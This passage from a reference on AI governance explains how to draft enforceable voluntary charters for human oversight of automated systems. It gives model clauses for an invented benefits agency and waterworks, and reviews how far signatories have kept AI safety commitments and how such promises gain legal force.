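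Some promises should have no exceptions. If the stop switch doesn't work, the waterworks needs to repair it or run the plant by hand, because written reasons for doing neither wouldn't protect anyone.

### The evidence to publish

The eight White House commitments gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators before scoring the companies. The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

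These scores measure what companies disclosed by the end of 2024. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. This limits the study, but it is a bigger flaw in the commitments, because outsiders could not tell whether a promise had been kept. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion.

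"The signatory will report regularly on its oversight" is easy to accept but invites a brochure. It is better to attach one piece of evidence to each promise:

| Promise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have time to check | Number of flags and reviewers' hours |
| Reviewers catch errors | Results on planted errors, including correct outputs they wrongly overturned |
| Operators can stop the controller in time | Times from the latest drills, including one at night |
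| Claimants get a new decision | Number of objections, how many succeeded and how long they took |
| Exceptions are rare | The full list, with reasons and end dates |

A signatory can leave out details that would help an attacker or a fraudster. For example, the waterworks can publish how long a shutdown took without revealing where the switch is.

### Precision against the number of signatories

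Each of these changes gives some organisations a reason not to sign. A hospital may be unable to accept the agency's 12 minutes, and a small charity may have no one to plant errors. The vague sentence would attract far more signatories. But Punzi and colleagues point out that voluntary texts leave so much discretion that organisations apply them unevenly, and a long list of signatories can hide that unevenness.

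Companies that signed the White House commitments earlier tended to score higher, and the six best scores all belonged to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers. Later signatories may have been less committed, but they may also have had fewer people to write public reports, or signed promises designed for a different kind of company. The scores therefore don't show that including more companies in itself weakened the commitments.

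The Society of Authors' charter is fairly specific about practical steps. In October 2026 it listed seven signatories, including the Society itself, but it was too new for that number to prove much.

A drafter can ease the trade-off in two ways. One is to let organisations state which commitments they intend to meet, as the AI Pact did. Its signatories also agreed to let the AI Office publish their choices. This brings in organisations that could not accept the whole text, but each can pick the promises that require it to change nothing. The other way is to fix what every signatory must specify and let each fill in the figure. The agency would write "12 minutes", and a hospital would write its own number. A signatory could still write "one minute", but the figure would be visible to everyone.

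For oversight, a clause with blanks that each signatory fills in is better than a menu of commitments, because every task needs figures, even though the right ones vary. A menu can then cover extras, such as a second independent review. If some potential signatories won't accept even the blanks, having fewer signatories is probably better than dropping the requirement, unless the charter's only purpose is to show wide support for a principle.

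### Making the clause fit with the law

A charter cannot lower a legal duty. If the agency's charter allows an exception that the GDPR forbids, the GDPR still applies. Including this sentence in the charter prevents misunderstandings: "These promises add to the signatory's legal duties and do not replace or limit any of them." The Council of Europe similarly describes its HUDERIA guidance as having no legal effect and reminds states that they must still fully meet their obligations under the Council's AI convention.

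If signatories also want to state that the charter isn't legally binding, they should keep that statement narrow. The arrangement between the UK and Rwanda rules out conferring "any right on any individual". If a charter for claimants copied those words, people might think they had lost their ordinary right to appeal. It is enough to write "This charter does not itself create legal rights, and it leaves existing rights unchanged".

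Drafters can avoid arguments over wording by borrowing terms from a statute. The AI Act already defines "provider" and "deployer" and lists what an overseer must be able to do, such as "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The charter should give the date of the version it borrows from, because legislators amended the Act in 2026.

Borrowing the statute's scope is riskier than borrowing its verbs, because a charter that covers only "high-risk systems within the meaning of the AI Act" could leave out the dosing controller at a waterworks that the government hasn't designated as critical. It is better to borrow only the verbs and define the scope in the charter itself.

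A charter can add commitments where the law requires nothing, such as a minimum time for a check or staff who can set the chlorine dose by hand. It can also take effect before the AI Act's main duties apply and the technical standards are ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standard on quality management had come out that month and the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development. Bauer argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. That somewhat understates what other laws and a well-tested charter can do, but it is a good reason to repeat the charter's promises in the contract with the supplier, where "shall" is the right verb.

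Drafters should be careful about when the promises end. The companies that signed the White House commitments intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. If the waterworks copied that condition, it could drop its manual fallback as soon as Article 14 of the AI Act applied, although Article 14 doesn't require one. A safer wording is "Each promise continues until a law requires at least as much."

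### A model clause for the benefits agency

*This reference's own drafting.*

> 1. **Scope.** This clause covers the fraud model and any other automated system that the agency uses, or that others use on its behalf, to flag claims or to delay, reduce or stop payments. It applies whether or not a person approves the output.
> 2. **Responsibility.** The head of claims is responsible for keeping these promises.
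> 3. **Check before effect.** The agency will not delay, reduce or stop a payment because of a flag until a caseworker has read the claim file and confirmed the flag.
> 4. **Powers.** Any caseworker can cancel a flag and release the payment. Any team leader can suspend the model. Neither needs permission, and the agency will not penalise anyone for using these powers in good faith.
> 5. **Faults.** If a team leader suspends the model because of a suspected fault, caseworkers will have two working days to recheck all payments on hold because of its flags. The agency will release any payment that they have not rechecked by then. Caseworkers will choose which claims to check until the model is back in use.
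> 6. **Time.** The agency will allow at least 12 minutes for each check. If caseworkers cannot check every flag at that pace, payments on the unchecked claims will continue.
> 7. **Claimants.** When the agency holds a payment, it will tell the claimant on the same day that a model flagged the claim, which facts led to the decision and how to object. If the claimant objects, a caseworker who took no part in the decision will decide again within three working days. If the agency misses this deadline, it will release the payment.
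> 8. **Exceptions.** The chief executive can delay the explanation in paragraph 7 for up to 30 days to protect an investigation, and will record the reasons in writing. The agency will still tell the claimant about the hold and how to object. No other exceptions apply.
> 9. **Evidence.** Every year the agency will publish the number of flags, caseworkers' hours, the results of tests with planted errors, the number and outcome of objections, and the number of exceptions with a summary of the reasons.
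> 10. **Law.** These promises add to the agency's legal duties and do not replace or limit any.

Paragraph 3 is the most important. It protects the claimant's rent money while the file is in the queue, and it helps the agency avoid holding payments through a solely automated decision. The drawback is that paragraph 6 lets unchecked payments continue in a busy month. An agency that finds this too generous can hire more reviewers or have the model flag fewer claims, but it should not change the 12 minutes unless it has measured how long a proper check takes.

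### A model clause for the waterworks

*This reference's own drafting.*

> 1. **Scope.** This clause covers the dosing controller and any other automated system that can change how the waterworks treats drinking water, whether or not the law classes it as high-risk.
> 2. **Responsibility.** The operations manager is responsible for keeping these promises. The shift operator oversees the controller.
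> 3. **Powers.** The shift operator can replace any dose, suspend the controller, or disconnect it from the pumps with a switch that works even if the controller has failed. The operator needs no permission, and the waterworks will not penalise anyone for a shutdown made in good faith.
> 4. **Time to act.** The waterworks will provide the alarms, independent readings and staff that an operator needs to notice a dangerous dose, correct it and close the outlet before the water reaches the first homes. The time limit is currently 20 minutes on every shift.
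> 5. **Faster faults.** If no operator could act in time, an automatic safeguard will block the dangerous action. Only a person can restart the process.
> 6. **Safe state.** When the operator disconnects the controller, the pumps will switch to a preset dose that the waterworks has tested as safe for at least two hours. If that dose is unsafe in the circumstances, the operator will keep the outlet closed.
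> 7. **Manual control.** A trained operator will take over dosing by hand within one hour. Every shift will include someone qualified to do this, and a second qualified person will be able to arrive within that hour. Both will practise every month and take a test every year.
> 8. **Drills.** The waterworks will test paragraphs 3 to 7 twice a year, once at night. If a drill fails, the waterworks will tighten the controller's limits or add qualified staff until a new drill succeeds.
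> 9. **Exceptions.** The chief executive can postpone a drill by up to 30 days and will publish the reasons. No other exceptions apply.
> 10. **Evidence.** The waterworks will publish the times from each drill. Within 30 days of a serious dosing error, it will publish what the operator saw and did, and how long the response took. It will answer residents' written questions within ten working days.
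> 11. **Law.** These promises add to the waterworks' legal duties and do not replace or limit any of them.

The numbers come from the invented plant, and another waterworks would have to measure its own. Paragraph 7 costs the most to meet. A small plant with four operators may struggle to keep a second qualified person within an hour's reach at all times, but it could share one with a neighbouring town. If it can't find anyone, it should not promise manual control, and it should consider carefully whether to let the controller set doses unattended.

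### A shorter clause for a general charter

*This reference's own drafting.*

> Each signatory will publish a list of the automated systems, used by it or on its behalf, that can injure someone or materially influence a decision about a person's rights. A system belongs on the list even if a person approves its output. For each system, the signatory will name the role responsible for oversight and give overseers the information, time and authority to override outputs and to stop the system safely before serious harm occurs. Where nobody could act in time, it will install an automatic safeguard. It will ensure that trained staff can carry on the task without the system, or show that people can safely do without the task. If a system prepares, recommends or takes a decision that harms someone's rights, the signatory will explain the decision. If that person objects, someone who took no part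 in it will decide again by a published deadline. The signatory will test these arrangements every year and publish the results. Any exception needs published reasons, an end date and the approval of someone outside the team that runs the system. These promises add to legal duties and do not replace or limit them.

This version contains no figures, so a bank, a hospital and a waterworks could all sign it. Each would still have to publish its own list, roles and deadlines.

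### Warning signs in a draft

"The final decision rests with a human" is probably the most common of the phrases that look reassuring but deserve a second reading. Baum and Laux contrast Article 22 of the GDPR, which as worded is about whether a human was present in the decision, with Article 14 of the AI Act, which is about whether the oversight is effective. They conclude that a person who watches the system and can step in may protect people better than one who has to approve everything. Which works better depends on the task, but either person needs time to do the job.

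A human's involvement can also exempt a system from rules, under the GDPR and elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's abandoned directive on AI liability would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did. Their test for such claims, which also works on charters, is to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

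| Phrase in the draft | What can go wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Where appropriate" | Nobody has to decide whether it is appropriate | Name who decides, and require published reasons and an end date |
| "The final decision rests with a human" | The human has seconds for each case | Add the minimum time, what the person has to read, and what happens when the queue is too long |
| "A human can stop the system at any time" | Nobody can do the task afterwards | Describe the safe state, how long it lasts, and who takes over |
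| "This charter covers decisions made without human involvement" | A rubber stamp takes the system out of scope | "Whether or not a person approves the output" |
| "The system can be overridden" | Nobody on site may be able to do it | "The shift operator can override the system" |
| "Human in the loop" | The human only labelled training data | State who does what, and before which decision |
| "Until regulation applies" | A weaker law ends a stronger promise | "Until a law requires at least as much" |

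## Giving a voluntary promise consequences

A claimant who reads the benefits agency's clause can tell when the agency has broken it, but the agency may still face no consequences. A charter's organisers can impose some themselves by publishing names and reports, sending in reviewers and removing members that fail to comply. Buyers, regulators, courts and legislators have stronger powers, but they can rarely use them when a promise is vague.

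An organisation that writes its own charter can also build the consequence into the promise. In the model clause, the agency releases the payment if it misses the deadline for a new decision, so the claimant doesn't have to wait for anyone to punish the agency. This works well for duties with a deadline, but it does little for an operator who shuts down a system and whose managers quietly hold it against them.

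### What a charter's organisers can do

The organisers first need an accurate list of who has signed. The Society of Authors asks whoever signs its charter to confirm that they are the organisation's legal representative, which makes it harder for the organisation to blame a junior employee later. The Paris Call lacks a single authoritative list. Stanciuc counts Sakana AI among ten companies that signed, but Government.nl's copy lists nine and leaves it out. A journalist checking whether Sakana AI has built a shutdown mechanism therefore can't be sure that it promised one.

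Each signatory should also name an officer responsible for the promise. Chief executives signed the Paris Call, but a chief executive answers for everything a company does and can easily fail to assign this promise to anyone. If the agency's head of claims has to sign the yearly report, that person has a reason to read it first.

The report should include a response to every clause, so that a missing one is visible. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promise at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about safety testing. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published its safety findings only weeks later. Google maintained that it had kept its commitments. The lawmakers could make the accusation because the promise and the model's release date were public, but they could not impose a penalty.

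Outside review can correct the obvious weakness of self-reporting. The Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, campaigners, academics and investors, has independent assessors examine how its member companies handle government demands for users' data. The assessors can look at internal cases that other outsiders never see. But companies sit on the board that judges the results, so the review is not fully independent.

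Some of the largest AI developers made a similar promise on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards. The external audits could matter most, if the auditors can see internal records and publish what they find. Basu (2026) was less impressed, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

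Organisers can also remove signatories. In March 2024 the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, withdrew its recognition of commitments by more than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Unilever, because they had missed the deadline for submitting their targets. There is no well-known case of an AI charter doing the same. Organisers have a reason to avoid it, since they lose a famous name and perhaps a membership fee, so the rule should take effect without a vote. *This reference's own drafting:*

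> The secretariat will publish a dated list of signatories and the officer responsible for each. Every year the officer will sign a report that answers each clause with evidence. Every three years a reviewer chosen by the secretariat will check the reports against internal records and publish the result. If a signatory is 60 days late with a report or with a correction the reviewer has asked for, the secretariat will mark it "in breach" on the list. After six months in breach, the secretariat will remove the signatory from the list and publish the reasons.

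The evidence for each clause could include planted-error test results. The 60 days apply only to paperwork. If the stop switch fails, the waterworks' own clause already requires it to act at once.

### Purchasing conditions and contracts

A buyer can turn a supplier's promise into a legal duty by writing it into the contract. Amsterdam did this early, with standard terms for buying algorithmic systems. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission later built on those terms for its model AI clauses, and the version for high-risk systems includes human oversight. If a system doesn't meet the clauses, a city that uses them can refuse to pay or claim damages, depending on the contract, without waiting for the AI Act to apply.

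The best-known case of a group promise with contractual force comes from the clothing industry. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. No brand had to sign, but those that did accepted binding arbitration. Two global unions later brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make their suppliers repair dangerous factories. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million.

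The unions could bring those cases because they were parties to the agreement. The supply contract at the waterworks is only between the waterworks and its supplier, so a resident usually can't enforce it, and the waterworks may choose not to in order to stay on good terms with the supplier. A town that owns the waterworks could instead make the oversight clause a condition of the operating licence, or give a residents' group the right to start arbitration. A benefits agency could give a claimants' association the same right, though few agencies will want to, and their reluctance is some evidence that it would work.

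### Misleading claims

A company that advertises a promise it doesn't keep may break consumer law. For example, companies could choose whether to certify that they followed the principles of the Privacy Shield, a former arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a false claim of participation as deception, and it brought dozens of such cases.

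The FTC has applied the same law to AI. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. A provider that advertises "full human control" without having tested its stop switch could face a similar complaint.

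Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader can break the law by failing to keep a commitment in a code of conduct it claims to follow. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the failure must be likely to affect what a consumer decides to buy. "A caseworker reads every file before we stop a payment" would be firm and verifiable enough, but a promise "to promote human oversight" almost certainly would not.

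This route helps least in the two invented examples. A benefits agency isn't selling anything when it decides a claim, and residents can't usually choose another waterworks, so it is hard to argue that the charter influenced a purchase. The companies that sold the agency its model and the waterworks its controller are more exposed, although in the EU a separate law covers misleading advertising to business customers.

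Consumer law can also discourage promises. A company that signs a precise charter takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by not signing, so its lawyers may change "will" to "aims to". Purchasing conditions can offset this if they reward companies that sign.

### What courts do with a public promise

Courts sometimes use a voluntary text to decide how careful an organisation should have been. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue Vedanta, the British parent company of a copper mine that they said had polluted their water. Vedanta had published material describing its responsibility for standards at its mines. The court explained that a parent company may owe a duty to outsiders if it publicly presents itself as supervising a subsidiary, even if it doesn't do so. The parties settled in 2021 without admission of liability, so no court decided whether Vedanta had been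 negligent.

By similar reasoning, a resident made ill by chlorine could cite the waterworks' promise to have a qualified operator on every shift. The promise would make it harder for the waterworks to argue that nobody could expect such a precaution, though it wouldn't prove negligence.

A court may even use a text that the defendant never signed. In 2021 a Dutch court relied partly on the UN's non-binding principles on business and human rights when it ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45%. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 because it found no basis for that figure, though it agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. So soft law can help to establish a duty but still be too vague to establish how much the duty requires. A charter with numbers would give a court a firmer basis for deciding that.

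In England, a court can also hold a public body to a clear promise on which people have relied. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled that a health authority could not close a home for severely disabled people after promising Pamela Coughlan and a few other residents that they could live there for life. A claimant could try the same argument against a benefits agency that broke its charter promise by stopping a payment before any caseworker had read the file. That claim would be harder to win, because the agency made its promise to thousands of people and might have a good public reason to change its policy. A statement that the charter creates no legal rights would probably weaken the claim too, so drafters who want claimants to have this option should leave it out.

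No court appears to have used an AI oversight charter in any of these ways in a leading judgment yet. A drafter should therefore treat these consequences as only possible, and should not substitute them for the agency's ordinary appeals process.

### From charter to statute

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of voluntary text on human oversight becoming a legal duty, but it also shows that legislators may adopt a charter's vocabulary and leave out its strictest promise. The Commission's 2020 white paper, which built on the 2019 ethics guidelines, gave four examples of oversight, as Griesel and Matschak show: approval beforehand, review afterwards, monitoring with the power to step in, and built-in limits at which a person takes over. Article 14 is closest to monitoring. It doesn't generally require approval or review, the two that would help a claimant most. A 2021 Commission plan also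 opposed using AI as the sole decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum, but the final Act allows exceptions to its two-person check in those same fields.

The process was also slow. Article 14 first applies in December 2027, more than eight and a half years after the guidelines of April 2019. California moved much faster with a different promise. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish such a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The companies' earlier promise made the law easier to write and made it awkward for them to argue that the duty was impossible to meet.

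CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the White House accord as a set of voluntary standards. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to give them legal force. Until it does, a company can break the "morally binding" accord without breaking the law.

### Whether signatories keep voluntary AI promises

The evidence suggests that companies partly keep many of their promises and are better at publishing documents than at showing results. Most studies measure what organisations disclose, so none gives a true rate of compliance.

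Wang and colleagues found an average disclosure score of 53% for the 2023 White House commitments. The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. The 20 companies that eventually signed promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. By the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, the evaluation organisation METR had found published frameworks from 12 of them (60%).

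*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8% and 35%. These scores are low, but the companies had never promised to meet all 65 criteria, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its framework suggests. The study is therefore better evidence that the promise was loose than that companies broke it.

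The OECD runs a voluntary reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima process. It opened in February 2025, and 20 organisations filed reports in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They answered the same questions about matters such as how they identify risks and test their systems, so their answers are easier to compare than company blog posts. But the organisations described their own practices, and nobody audited the answers.

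New Zealand's Algorithm Charter is the most relevant to the benefits agency because government agencies signed it. In 2021, the consultancy Taylor Fry carried out the review promised after the charter's first year, mainly by asking agencies and outside experts about their experience. Support for the charter was almost universal, but agencies had trouble putting it into practice and wanted clearer guidance and more help, especially those with few specialists. The review did not test whether claimants could get a wrong decision changed, so it can't show whether the charter's oversight promise worked.

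Binding rules don't guarantee compliance either. US agencies left gaps in their records even under a mandatory memorandum with a fixed deadline, although the deadline did make some of them pause or retire systems.

Across these cases, signatories seem most likely to do what someone can easily check by a known date. The Society of Authors' charter includes such a promise. Each signatory must put its AI policy on its website, and anyone could check all seven signatories in an hour.

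### The criticism of the Paris Call

The main criticism of the Paris Call is that it sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. CeSIA, the French safety group that considers the call toothless, had made a related complaint before the Paris meeting. In *Attachez vos ceintures*, it pointed out that nobody can sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without outside certification, while AI developers assess themselves against limits they have chosen. The group also helped run a workshop on international red lines at the time of India's AI summit, according to its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*.

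President Macron justifies the declaration by saying that the risks are real and that countries and companies have to act together. The declaration also states that no state or company can manage these risks alone. Macron named three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, faster alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that about 50 participants joined the talks.

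None of this answers the complaint about deadlines. The text is also weaker than Macron's account of it. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that starting now would not be consistent with its existing practices.

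Its backers can argue more convincingly from the text that common limits could come later, because signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to building a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. These may be the declaration's most useful means of enforcement, because employees are often the first to know that a promise is false. The benefits agency could copy this by letting caseworkers report breaches directly to the outside reviewer.

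For now, though, CeSIA is right. Where no authority has set a standard, there is nothing to strictly comply with, and the common framework has no due date. The declaration calls for "tangible and immediate results", so it is reasonable to expect at least the promised public repository of evaluation findings within a year.

The declaration's reach is also limited. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how well they can work without the United States, China, Google and Meta. The declaration is still open to new signatories. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord only six weeks earlier, so they don't object to all voluntary promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. When there are several charters, a company can sign the one that suits it and still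 tell the public that it has made a safety commitment.

### Whether charters prepare the law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary charters argue that they are quick, cross borders, and give legislators something to build on. Speed is the easiest to confirm. The Dumfries House group finished in under three months, while the EU took more than three years to turn a proposed AI Act into law. The Society of Authors cites the lack of regulation as a reason for its charter, which it calls a "small but significant step" and not a solution.

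The claim about borders is half true. Governments as different as Norway, Bahrain and Sierra Leone can sign the Paris Call without changing their laws, but the two countries that lead in AI stayed out. The AI Act and SB 53 are good evidence for the claim about preparing the law, but both are successful cases, and nobody has counted the charters that didn't lead to laws.

Critics reply that a voluntary promise can take the pressure off legislators. Europe's carmakers are the classic example. In 1998 they promised the European Commission that their new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, but the average for new cars in the EU that year was about 154. After waiting ten years for a promise that the carmakers didn't keep, the EU set a legal target of 130 grams for 2015, and the industry met it two years early. The law was only part of the reason, because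 fuel prices and the financial crisis also changed what people bought, and laboratory tests understated emissions.

The claim that voluntary charters delay AI legislation is plausible but unproven. Proving it would require evidence that legislators would have acted sooner without the charter, and in the EU, the Commission that commissioned the voluntary guidelines later proposed the law. The White House accord will be a better test, because the government is openly choosing between keeping it voluntary and making it binding.

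The other criticism is that charters improve the reputation of firms that change nothing. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared US chemical companies inside and outside an industry programme called Responsible Care. Members had promised to improve their environmental performance, but they improved more slowly than non-members. At that time the programme had no outside checks and did not expel members for poor performance. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

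The finding comes from chemical plants in the 1990s rather than AI companies, and dirtier firms may have had more reason to join, but it fits the AI evidence well enough to guide a drafter. A charter with reports, outside review and a real risk of removal is worth having while the law is missing or incomplete. If a charter's organisers won't accept any of these, a government shouldn't count the charter as a reason to postpone legislation. A government can reduce the risk of delay by announcing at the outset when it will legislate if signatories fail. The town council that owns the waterworks could do the same on a smaller scale by giving the plant a year to pass its takeover drills and then making them a condition of the licence.
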